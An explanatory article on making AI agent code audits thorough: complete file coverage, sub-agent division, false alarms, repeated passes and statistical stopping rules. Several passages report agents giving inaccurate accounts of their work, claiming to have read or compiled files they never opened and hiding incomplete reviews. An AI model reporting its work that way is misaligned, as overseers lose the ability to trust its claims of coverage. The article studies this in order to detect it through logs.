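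Each item therefore needs one of three answers: a problem found, with its location; checked and nothing found, with the files read and what the agent tried; or not checked, with a reason. Software can reject a report with blanks, and it should compare each "nothing found" answer with the log, since agents sometimes claim to have analysed files they never opened. A general statement that there are no other problems does not replace an answer for each item. In one example from the X-ray study, a list did not mention effusion but ended with a note that no other abnormalities were visible. Both models that read it still rejected the correct statement that there was no effusion.

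### An instruction for the shop

The shop could put these results into a short instruction:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Report every problem you find, of any kind, including problems that are not on the checklist." | Agents stopped reporting crashes and memory leaks when the scope excluded them. |
| "Include problems you suspect but cannot prove, and rate your confidence. A second reviewer will test them." | Claude left more real defects unreported when it had to supply evidence. |
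| "Look for at least 25 problems that are not in our issue tracker. If you find fewer, say so and explain why you stopped." | A target made DeepSeek find more. On code with few defects, the agents admitted falling short. |
| "Count problems with the same cause as one." | One audit split a single cause into ten findings. |
| "A serious finding or a completed checklist is not a reason to stop." | Report forms can end a search early, and the successful target told agents that having reviewed the files was no reason to stop. |

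The second line is true only if the shop has a second reviewer. The number in the third line should be higher than the number of problems the agent usually reports without a target, since a target of 25 made no difference to a model that already reported 30.

The checklist can then be brief, with one of the three answers required for each item:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Can anything a visitor types reach a database command? | The agent would probably check this anyway, but a required answer shows whether it did. |
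| What happens if two identical requests arrive at once, on every page that moves money? | Diagnosis checklists helped only when they included the right answer. |
| Which payment methods, currencies or order types does the code accept but fail to handle? | Agents report this kind of bug less than half as often as maintainers fix it, as a share of all bugs. |
| Which functions are safe only under conditions that their documentation leaves out? | No unguided audit found a new case of this. |
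| What else is wrong? | The other items must not become the limits of the search. |

The evidence for these lines is uneven. The reasons for the target and the evidence rules come from experiments on agents, but the item about simultaneous requests relies on an experiment with people diagnosing patients. The lines could also interfere with one another, since DeepSeek found more new defects with the target alone than with all four pieces of guidance. The shop should therefore test the whole instruction on code with planted flaws, including at least one that the checklist doesn't mention.

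## Making the agent read everything

An agent may leave files unread even when its instructions tell it to review them all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every set of files was small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, read at least part of every file in only 47 of 100 runs. Agents reported a planted flaw 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

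A team can take the choice of what to read away from the agent. Ordinary software then runs the inspection in four steps:

1. List every unit, such as a file, a transcript or a document, before any agent starts.
2. Give each unit to a separate model call or sub-agent, which is an agent started to do one part of a larger job.
3. Record a result for every unit: the problems found, "nothing found" or "not completed".
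4. Merge the results into one report and combine duplicates.

In the shop's audit, the refund file would go to a reader that has never seen the login flaw, so that flaw couldn't end or steer the reader's search. The method guards against early termination, and against subsequent search misses when the two flaws are in different files. A reader could still overlook a second flaw in the same file, or fail to recognise a difficult flaw.

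The list in step 1 has to be complete. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed the fourth incident because it left out a batch of transcripts, and assigning a separate reader to each listed transcript would not have caught it.

### Ten collections, read in part or in full

The MExAS benchmark shows how much reading everything can help. Zhang and colleagues built it from ten collections of labelled documents in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. Each collection held about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, and about 4% to 8% of them were targets, such as contract clauses about exclusivity.

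The researchers first tested whether the agents could judge documents that someone handed to them. Each agent received 100 documents per task, half of which were targets. All three agents scored about 93% or 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They then searched random halves of the collections by themselves. For comparison, a simple program made a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document in batches of up to 20:

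| | Recall | Precision | Cost of all ten tasks | New tokens used, relative to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | $36 | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | $173 | 0.08 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | $317 | 2.56 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | $29 | 1.61 times |

In the search, the agents' F1 fell to between 56% and 64%, but this exaggerates how much worse they did, because precision falls when targets are rarer. An agent that finds 93% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of other documents has a precision of 93% when half the documents are targets. When only 5% are targets, the same agent has a precision of about 41%. Recall doesn't depend on the share of documents that are targets, so it is the fairer comparison. It fell by 30 points for Sol, 23 for Astra and 12 for Opus.

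Luna found almost as many targets as Opus for less than a tenth of the cost. Most of the saving came from Luna's lower price per token, since Opus and its sub-agents used only 1.6 times as many tokens as Luna. Luna also cost less than Sol, which read very little. However, Luna ran once per task and the agents ran ten times, so the one-point difference in recall between Luna and Opus means little. More of Luna's reports were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check the cheap reader's list, but did not test this.

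Reading everything helped most in large collections. On the contract clauses, which almost fit in a context window, all four systems found about 91% of the targets. On the largest collection, Luna found 82% and Sol found 20%. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to their full size, Sol's average recall fell from 80% to 48%, while Opus's fell only from 84% to 81%.

These experiments measure incomplete search, not the effect of a first finding. They also don't show whether Luna became less likely to flag a document after flagging another in the same batch. Researchers could test this by starting otherwise identical batches with either an obvious target or a clean document.

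### Filtering with rules and reading with sub-agents

The filtering rules that the Codex agents wrote take little compute, but they miss problems the agents did not anticipate. In a fact-checking task, Astra looked for claims containing words that were missing from the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. Both numbers appeared in the evidence, so the rule did not flag the claim.

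Opus used sub-agents in 99 of its 100 runs, with a median of about 57 per run, all running on Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. In the programming task, Opus ran the sample tests, as Sol had, but it also assigned every program to a sub-agent and warned the sub-agents that passing the tests was no evidence of correctness. With their help, Opus found 214 of the 221 faulty programs that passed every sample test, while Sol found 24.

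One of those programs calculated how many four-seat taxis a party of children needed by dividing the number of children by four, although each group of friends had to ride together. A sub-agent tried groups of three, three and two, which need three taxis, but the program returned two. Checking this thoroughly on half the collection cost an average of $111 per run with Opus and $7 with Sol. In the run on the full collection that found the 214 programs, the judge had accepted 207 of the 501 programs that Opus reported.

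Opus decided how to divide the work, and it did not always have the documents read in full. To find medical articles that reported certain drug reactions, it screened them by keyword and sent its sub-agents only excerpts. One article mentioned thrombocytopenia, a shortage of platelets in the blood, in 18 sentences. The sub-agent received the first seven, which linked the shortage to COVID-19, and gave the article a low score. It could have opened the whole article but did not, so it missed a later passage about an antibiotic that might have been the cause. In that run, 196 of the 232 missed answers had passed the keyword screen and then scored below the cut-off. The software should therefore control what each sub-agent receives as well as how many sub-agents there are.

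### How security teams divide code

When Anthropic searches for vulnerabilities, it gives each agent a different file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents start with the highest-rated files and work down. A final agent then checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

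Their stated reasons are that the agents find more varied bugs, that many copies can run at once, and that fewer copies report the same bug. About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

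Mozilla used a similar method for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), many agents ran at once on separate virtual machines, each searching one target file and saving its findings to shared storage. Mozilla used human judgement and automated signals to choose which parts of the code to search, so the agents did not cover all of it either.

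The internet company Cloudflare divides the work by type of attack as well as by place. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent session can usefully cover "maybe a tenth of a percent" of a 100,000-line repository before its context window fills up. Cloudflare runs about fifty agents at a time, each looking for one class of attack in a limited area. The agents flag areas they touched but did not cover thoroughly, and the software queues those areas for another pass. Cloudflare says this counteracts the model's tendency to drift towards attack classes that have already succeeded. That tendency resembles people's bias towards similar flaws, but Cloudflare gives no figures for it.

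*Build your own vulnerability harness*, by Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas, describes the later version as a grid, with areas of code along one side and attack classes along the other. In the shop's audit, one square would be "simultaneous requests in the refund code", and an agent would have to check it however many injection flaws other agents had found. The number of tasks grows quickly, since 100 areas and 10 attack classes make 1,000 tasks.

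These accounts come from teams with long experience of the problem, but none compares divided and undivided searches on the same budget. The best evidence that dividing the code helps is still the PROBE experiment, in which giving agents a few files at a time raised recall from under 1% to over 5%.

### Problems that span several files

Dividing the code can hide a flaw that no single file contains. Suppose one of the shop's files checks the customer's balance and another pays the refund. Each does its own job correctly, but nothing stops a second request from passing the check before the first payment goes through. A reader who sees only one of the files may find nothing wrong. MExAS can't measure how many flaws are missed this way, because its tasks let an agent judge each document separately.

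Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) recommends a final pass over the whole system, with the findings from each part as context. When Cloudflare's agents confirm a flaw in a shared library, Cloudflare starts another agent for each repository that uses the library, to check whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside. Jones and colleagues also let an agent start a new one to investigate when it notices something outside its assignment, and about 9% of tasks start this way. They write that inspecting the connections between components reveals more bugs than one might expect, but they don't give a number.

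If a final pass starts with every earlier finding in its context, those findings could bias its search, which is the problem that separate readers avoid. It might look mainly for more problems of the same kind, or treat the system as fully examined. The shop could also run another final pass that gets a map of how the files interact but no findings. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of pass.

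### False alarms grow with the number of files

Every extra file is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a project has 1,000 files, ten of which contain one flaw each. A reader finds 90% of the flaws and wrongly reports a problem in 2% of the clean files. The expected results are:

true reports = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false reports = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8, or about 20

Only 9 of the 29 reports are real, a precision of 31%, even though the reader correctly clears 98% of the clean files. If the project had 10,000 files and still only ten flaws, the reader would make about 200 false reports and its precision would fall to 4%.

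A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic. On the largest MExAS collection, Opus returned about 7,600 of the documents that did not count as answers, or 2.7% of them. Some of these apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues had another model review 1,000 of the agents' false positives across the ten tasks, and it judged the key wrong in 585 cases.

The shop could reduce false alarms by reading only the riskiest files. If the 300 highest-ranked files contained eight of the ten flaws, it would expect about seven true reports and six false ones. It would also avoid 70% of the reading, but it would miss the other two flaws. The shop should therefore list the remaining 700 files as unread.

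Checking the reports afterwards doesn't reduce coverage. Anthropic reports that having a separate agent try to disprove each finding roughly halved the rate of unexploitable findings. Requiring that agent to build a working attack brought the false-positive rate close to zero. In the example, removing half of the false reports would leave 9 true and 10 false, if the checker rejected no real ones. But failing to build an attack does not prove that a finding is false.

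The instructions to each reader matter too. In one MExAS run, Opus told its sub-agents that perhaps half of the clinical notes contained a medical error, but according to the answer key only 90 of the 2,338 notes did (fewer than 4%). The sub-agents flagged 241. Telling a reader that most files are clean might lower recall, though, because Cox and colleagues found that people who knew a display might be empty gave up sooner.

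### Merging adds errors of its own

The agent that combines the results has to decide what to do with doubtful ones. On the largest MExAS collection, Opus's sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as possible contradictions. Opus looked at 30 of them, judged about 23 to be real contradictions and included all 5,161. According to the answer key, 26% of the 5,161 were correct, so including them added about 1,360 correct documents and 3,800 wrong ones. This raised recall from 68% to 80% and lowered precision from 67% to 55%. Opus could have sent the doubtful documents to another reader instead.

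Asking for agreement between readers doesn't remove mistakes they share. After the first set of sub-agents had read the clinical notes, Opus gave all the notes to a second set, this time saying that the error rate was unknown. Opus's final list still contained 85 false positives, and both sets had flagged 71 of them.

Duplicates are another source of error. Cloudflare's system had 13,841 findings, including some from another tool, and 5,442 of them were duplicates. Checking every pair would take about 96 million comparisons, so the software first picks out findings that share details such as files, functions or unusual words. An agent then decides whether one fix would resolve several of them.

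Merging two separate findings loses a problem that the search had already found. For example, the shop's refund page and gift-card page might both mishandle simultaneous requests. Anthropic advises counting these as two problems if each needs its own fix, and as one if a single missing protection causes both. Keeping the original findings attached to each merged entry would let an engineer undo a bad merge.

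### Checking coverage from the log

An agent's own account of what it read is poor evidence of coverage. In 80% of the incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. In another experiment with six models, requiring agents to use sub-agents raised coverage. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

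The tool log is better evidence because it records the text that the model received. A file's name in a command or a directory listing does not show that the model saw its contents. To check a file, Smyth and colleagues look for lines that appear in no other file, then search for those lines in what the tools returned. Zhang and colleagues do the same with five-word sequences:

exposure of document *i* = |*G*ᵢ ∩ *T*| / |*G*ᵢ|

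Here *G*ᵢ is the set of sequences found only in document *i*, and *T* is the set of sequences in the text that reached the model. *T* excludes the agent's own messages and commands but includes text sent to sub-agents. If 200 sequences are found only in the refund file and 50 of them are in *T*, the file's exposure is 25%.

The threshold for counting a file as read makes a large difference. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the model had seen one distinctive line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. It would be safer for an audit to require that the agent read every line of code, and to list any ranges it has not read, because an agent can stop reading just before the flaw.

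The software should also compare its original list of files with the results, and it must not count a failed call as "nothing found". Jones and colleagues warn that an error from the model's provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked successful, which makes a failed task look finished. Their software runs a task again if the agent reports no findings. In the 1,000-file example, this rule would repeat about 970 files, nearly all of them clean. Repeating only the files where the log shows missing lines or an error would take fewer runs.

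A log shows what text a model received, but not whether the model judged it correctly. In the Opus run on the largest MExAS collection, the system missed 2,359 answers, but its sub-agents had received at least half of the distinctive text of 2,345 of them. The logs rule out unread documents as the explanation for nearly all the misses. The shop would need to plant flaws in code to find out how often its own readers miss flaws in code they have read.

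## Repeating the search and deciding when to stop

Even agents that have read every file will have failed to recognise some flaws, and another pass gives them a second chance. In people, a second search can also prevent subsequent search misses, but only under certain conditions.

### Taking the first target away

In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) varied what happened to a target after someone found it. People did better on the second target if the first one disappeared or changed to a distinctive colour. Replacing the first target with an ordinary distractor did not help. They concluded that the memory of the found target interferes more than the sight of it.

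Removing the target reduced the misses but did not eliminate them. Cain and colleagues then tried an approach inspired by airport security, where officers take a suspicious item out of a bag and X-ray the bag again. People searched 25 shapes for dark and faint Ts. When they clicked on a T, the trial ended, and the display later returned without that T for up to 15 more seconds. It returned after half a second in one experiment, and after people had searched two to four other displays in the other six.

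| Searchers | Display returned | Knew it would return | Faint T found when alone | Faint T found after a dark one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | After half a second | Yes | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| University | Three to five trials later | Yes | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| University | Three to five trials later | No | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| University | Three to five trials later | Yes | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| University | Three to five trials later | Yes, and a blue border marked it | 62.4% | 62.1% |
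| Airport officers | Three to five trials later | No | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| Airport officers | Three to five trials later | Yes | 64.9% | 65.7% |

The gap was significant only when the display reappeared immediately. Most of these experiments had about a dozen participants, too few for any one of them to rule out a modest effect, but both rates average 61.2% across the six experiments with a delay. Extra time can't explain the difference, because people got another 15 seconds in every experiment.

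These figures exclude displays in which people found the faint T first, which is the selection problem that Becker and colleagues identified. Their correction would explain at most about half of the nine-point gap in the first experiment. The same bias should also have produced a drop in the delayed experiments. No drop appeared, which is good evidence that the remedy works, at least for letters on a screen.

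It is less certain why repeating the search works. If finding a target uses up working memory, people should miss more second targets when they have something else to remember. Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, had 30 students remember four coloured squares while they searched. The students found 49.2% of second targets while remembering the squares and 49.6% without them.

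### Continuing, or starting again

The closest equivalent for an agent is to fix the login flaw, end the session and give the repaired code to a new agent. The new agent sees neither the flaw nor the record of finding it. It doesn't need to do unrelated work first, because its context window starts empty. If the fix will take a while, the shop can mask the flaw with a temporary secure login page.

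Fixing the flaw or starting a new agent may not be enough on its own. If the shop fixes the flaw but keeps the same agent, the work on the exploit stays in the agent's context window. This resembles replacing the found T with a distractor, which did not help people. If a new agent gets the unrepaired code, it will probably find the login flaw again and may spend just as long proving it.

A list of known findings can prevent that duplication. A security team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, checks everything its agents find against a running list of known, fixed and rejected issues (Baxevanis, 2026, *The triage is the product*). Without the list, the agents kept reporting the same closed issues. Another agent reviews what the team has accepted and rejected, tracks coverage, and writes new hypotheses for the searching agents to test. Baxevanis gives no figures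 for how much this helps.

It probably matters when the list of earlier findings is introduced. If the list is used only to check new findings after the search, it can't influence that search. Giving it to the agent at the start saves effort but puts the earlier findings back in the context window. In three of the audits by Momeu and Sen, DeepSeek mostly restated known issues and soon stopped, though the agents in the best audits had read the same list.

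No published study appears to have compared these options on the same code. A team could take audits that have just reported the login flaw and randomly assign each to continue, restart on the same code, restart with a list, or restart on repaired code. The team would need to give all four groups the same remaining budget, then compare how often each group finds the refund flaw.

### More than 20 rounds on one program

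Repeated audits with repairs in between can take a long time to finish. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. An agent with a clean context audited each program against its manual and sent it back for repairs until the program passed. Security audits followed, up to a limit of 20.

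The smallest programs needed only a few rounds. Make, which builds other software from source code, needed more than 20 rounds of checks against the manual and 14 rounds of security checks. Those numbers overstate how much each audit missed, because some repairs introduced new defects.

Other cases are clearer. In the text-search tool grep, an option described in the manual was missing from the program. Four rounds of audits missed it, as did the agents' own tests and the official test suite. In the file viewer less, four rounds of audits also missed eleven options that the program accepted but ignored.

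The agents also missed repeated examples of the same problem. In one security round on the program `less`, they fixed a place where it failed to close a file. They found three more in the next round and the last one two rounds after that. Shafique and colleagues recommend checking similar code whenever an audit finds a pattern, which would save rounds.

Some rounds made things worse. One audit of grep wrongly reported that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines such a limit as "unlimited". An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

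A program could pass the audits and still not work. After more than 20 rounds, `make` could build little beyond a simple C program. The repeated audits had missed this, and Shafique and colleagues discovered it by using `make` to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. The repairs took about another week.

A round that finds few defects is also weak evidence that an audit is complete. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nine rounds of auditing the instructions for a system of agents. The rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. A team that stopped after the fourth round, which found only two, would have missed 14 of the 51 defects.

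### What extra passes add

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how much repeated passes help when nothing is repaired between them. From a set of short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra read each function eight times, starting fresh every time.

One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If each reading had independently had a 10.7% chance of flagging each defective function, eight readings would have flagged about 60%. The shortfall means the readings tended to flag the same functions. The eight readings together also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Any serious complaint counted as a flag, so some defective functions may have been flagged for the wrong reason.

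The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, but repeating a pass is nearly useless if the model gives the same verdict every time. Dong ran a Claude model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, and the model changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective functions.

Larger searches also benefit from repetition. Paina and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times on their 20 software projects. A single run found 15.9% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and the five runs together found 26.7%, for about $820. The best single run by any model found 20.8% and cost $1,185. But the five runs produced 15,233 distinct findings to check, compared with 8,285 from the best single run.

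Merging the reports can remove some of the false ones. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each code change ten times, and another call to the same model combined the reviews. This raised recall from about 14% to 30%, while the published scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%.

A cruder filter keeps only findings that appear in several runs. In Paina and colleagues' ten runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 10.5% of the findings that appeared in every run matched a maintainer's fix, compared with 7.0% of those that appeared in a single run. But this filter would discard a refund flaw that appears in only one run in ten.

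Repeated scans can produce different findings even when they examine the same code. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans produced 243 distinct findings, only 56 of which appeared in every scan. When a scan lacked a finding that another had reported, the model had nearly always examined the same code and judged it a false alarm. Asking for another judgement therefore changed the findings in that system, while reading more code would have made little difference.

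### Mixing models and methods

Another model may flag problems that the first one misses. Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models, and together they flagged 48.2% of the defective functions but also 36.0% of the correct ones. The pool had more readings as well as more models, so this doesn't show how much using different models helped.

Switching models may have limited benefit, because different models tend to find the same bugs. Paina and colleagues sorted the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that none had. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, the figures would have been between 12% and 17% regardless of what Luna had found.

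*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that different models were good at finding different categories of error in a scientific benchmark. However, its answer key consisted of 12 defects that the audits themselves had found, so it could not reveal defects that every model missed.

A stronger model can be better than more passes with a weaker one. With four passes each, GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of Dong's defective functions than Terra did, with a similar false alarm rate.

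Adding a different method can help even more. In another of Dong's studies, a model found 65 of 140 faulty items of scientific data. A conventional program that checked the data against its documentation found 92, and the two together found 112. In a third study, a program that traced reported numbers to their sources caught none of 25 results that someone had falsified consistently in every file, while the model flagged 23 of them.

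The shop's refund flaw may need a different method too. Baxevanis writes that agents are bad at finding bugs in which each step is valid and only the order is wrong. The Ethereum team therefore has agents suggest sequences of steps and runs them in a test program. For the shop, the test would send two refund requests at once.

### Estimating what is left from the overlap

Two passes over the same code can give an estimate of how many problems remain. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags.

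Suppose one pass finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 6 in both. The first pass found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all problems. If its 12 problems are 60% of the total, there are 20 problems in all:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of problems found in the first and second passes, and *m* is the number found in both. The two passes found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about 4 remain.

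This works only if finding a flaw in one pass makes it no more or less likely to be found in the other. Shared blind spots violate that assumption. Suppose the code has 10 easy flaws, each with a 90% chance of being found in a pass, and 20 hard ones, each with a 15% chance. Each pass will find about 12 flaws, and about 8.6 will be found in both. The estimate is then about 17 flaws, although there are 30. After both passes, the shop would think one or two flaws were left when there were more than 14.

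Figures from repeated agent runs show the same bias. The table gives the estimate from an average pair of runs, calculated from the published overlaps, and the number of distinct findings that all the runs had produced:

| Repeated runs | Findings per run | Share also in another run | Estimated total from two runs | Distinct findings from all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Paina and colleagues) | 2,636 | 57% | about 4,600 | 7,472 in 10 runs |
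| Muse Spark 1.3 (Paina and colleagues) | 7,770 | 63% | about 12,300 | 15,233 in 5 runs |
| GPT-5 mini (*The History Is the Detector*) | 134 | 76% | about 176 | 243 in 10 runs |

All three estimates were lower than the number of findings that later runs produced, but these counts include some false findings. False findings can also make the estimate too high. If each of the shop's two passes included three false findings that the other pass didn't report, removing them leaves 9 and 7 findings, with 6 shared, and the estimate falls from 20 to 10.5. The shop should therefore discard false findings before calculating the estimate. It also shouldn't use a pass that received a list of earlier findings, because the list artificially reduces the overlap.

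The estimate can be much more accurate when the two inspectors work differently. In Dong's data study, the model and the conventional program found the same 45 faulty items. The formula gives 65 × 92 / 45, or about 133, close to the true total of 140. This single result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason to pair an agent with a tool that has different weaknesses.

More runs do not necessarily solve the problem. Paina and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the number of runs in which each finding appeared. Under a model in which every finding was equally likely, Luna's estimated total was 7,577. That was barely more than the 7,472 already seen, even though the last five runs alone had added 1,783. The only model that fitted had a core of frequent findings and an endless supply of rare ones. Since real code has a limited number of bugs, an endless supply would mean that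 a growing share of new findings are false. There would also be no fixed total from which to calculate how many findings remain.

### Estimating recall from planted flaws

The shop can plant flaws to estimate recall without comparing passes. If it plants 10 flaws and the audit finds 7, the estimated recall is 70%. If the audit also finds 14 real flaws, that suggests there are 20 real flaws in total.

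With only 10 planted flaws, however, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 35% to 93%, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to 40. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either way would take around 80 planted flaws. A smaller number can still provide a warning. In one review described by Smyth and colleagues, the agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them and missed two of the four planted flaws.

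The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. A model asked for typical bugs may produce the kind that models find easily. In Paina and colleagues' data, missing entries in lookup tables made up 5.1% of the bugs maintainers fixed but only 0.7% of what agents reported. A test without such bugs would probably overstate recall. Reintroducing flaws the shop has already fixed would be more realistic, as long as the agent can't see the fixes in the project's history.

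The code around the planted flaws may contain other flaws. In two of the studies, Dong read every flag on supposedly clean items and found that some pointed to real defects Dong had introduced by accident. These flags would otherwise have counted as false alarms.

### Problems that only one pass found

To decide whether to run another pass, the shop needs to know how many new problems that pass is likely to find, not how many remain in total. The Good-Turing method estimates the number of new problems from those that have appeared only once.

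Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a single pass finds problem *i*. After *r* independent passes, the expected number of problems found in exactly one of them is the sum of *r* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*r*−1). Dividing by *r* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*r*−1), which is the chance of missing each problem *r* − 1 times and then finding it, added up over all problems. That is the number of new problems expected from pass *r*. The next pass should find slightly fewer, so a reasonable estimate is:

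expected new problems ≈ problems found in exactly one pass / number of passes

In Tal and colleagues' study, for example, five runs produced 161 findings that Snyk's scanner had not reported. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five. A sixth run of the same scans should therefore produce about 80 / 5 = 16 new findings. Each run produced an average of 71 of these findings, so about 23% of the sixth run's would be new.

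In Momeu and Sen's 24 audits of one library, 15 new defects each appeared in only one audit, so another audit should find about 0.6 more on average. This estimate is rough because the audits used different models and instructions. Under Paina and colleagues' model, an eleventh run of Luna on the 20 projects would produce about 275 new findings.

Statisticians have good reason to trust the Good–Turing method for rare items. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it performs nearly as well as an ideal estimator with prior information about the true probabilities, although better methods now exist. *Forking* (2026) applied it to language models, using training text to estimate how often new text would continue in a way the training text never had. The estimates closely followed the pattern of the actual rates but were too low.

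The method predicts only what more passes of the same kind will find. A flaw that the agent can never recognise has a *p*ᵢ of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate for the shop could reach zero new problems with the refund flaw still in the code. The method also requires independent passes over unchanged code, so it doesn't apply to rounds with repairs in between, like those on make.

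### When another pass is worth its cost

Another pass is worth running if the expected value of the real problems it will find is greater than its cost, including the cost of checking its findings:

*e* × *s* × *V* > *C* + *e* × *t*

Here *e* is the expected number of new findings, *s* is the share of them that will be real, *V* is the value of finding a real problem, *C* is the cost of running the pass, and *t* is the cost of checking one finding.

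Suppose the shop has run five passes, and 10 findings have appeared in only one of them. It can expect about two new findings from a sixth pass. If half of those are real, the pass costs $20 and checking each finding costs $50, the shop will pay $120 on average to find one real problem. It should run the pass if finding a typical problem is worth more than that. The shop should estimate *s* from the findings that appeared only once, because findings that recur may be more likely to be real.

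Checking findings can cost far more than searching for them. A run of Luna on the 20 projects costs about $15, and an eleventh run is expected to produce 275 findings, at about five cents each. Checking them would cost $2,750 if each took $10 of an engineer's time. Baxevanis reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to judging whether they are real.

One pass that finds no new problems shouldn't be enough to end the search. If passes find an average of one new problem each, about 37% of them will find none by chance.

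Finding a serious flaw may be worth so much to the shop that the formula would justify many more passes. The shop should then compare another pass with other ways to spend the same money. Foraging theory treats stopping as a similar choice between staying and moving on, and *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* applies it to people looking for an unknown number of targets. Suppose three findings have each appeared in only one of ten passes. The shop can now expect 0.3 new findings from the next pass and, with the same costs as before, will pay about $233 for each real problem. For $200, an engineer could instead write a test that sends two refund requests at the same time. If the shop gives the test an even chance of exposing a real problem, the average cost is $400 per problem, so another pass is the better buy. But if one request in the shop's logs already looks as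 though it paid out twice, the chance may be nearer 90%. That would lower the cost to about $222 per problem, and the shop should write the test before it runs another pass.
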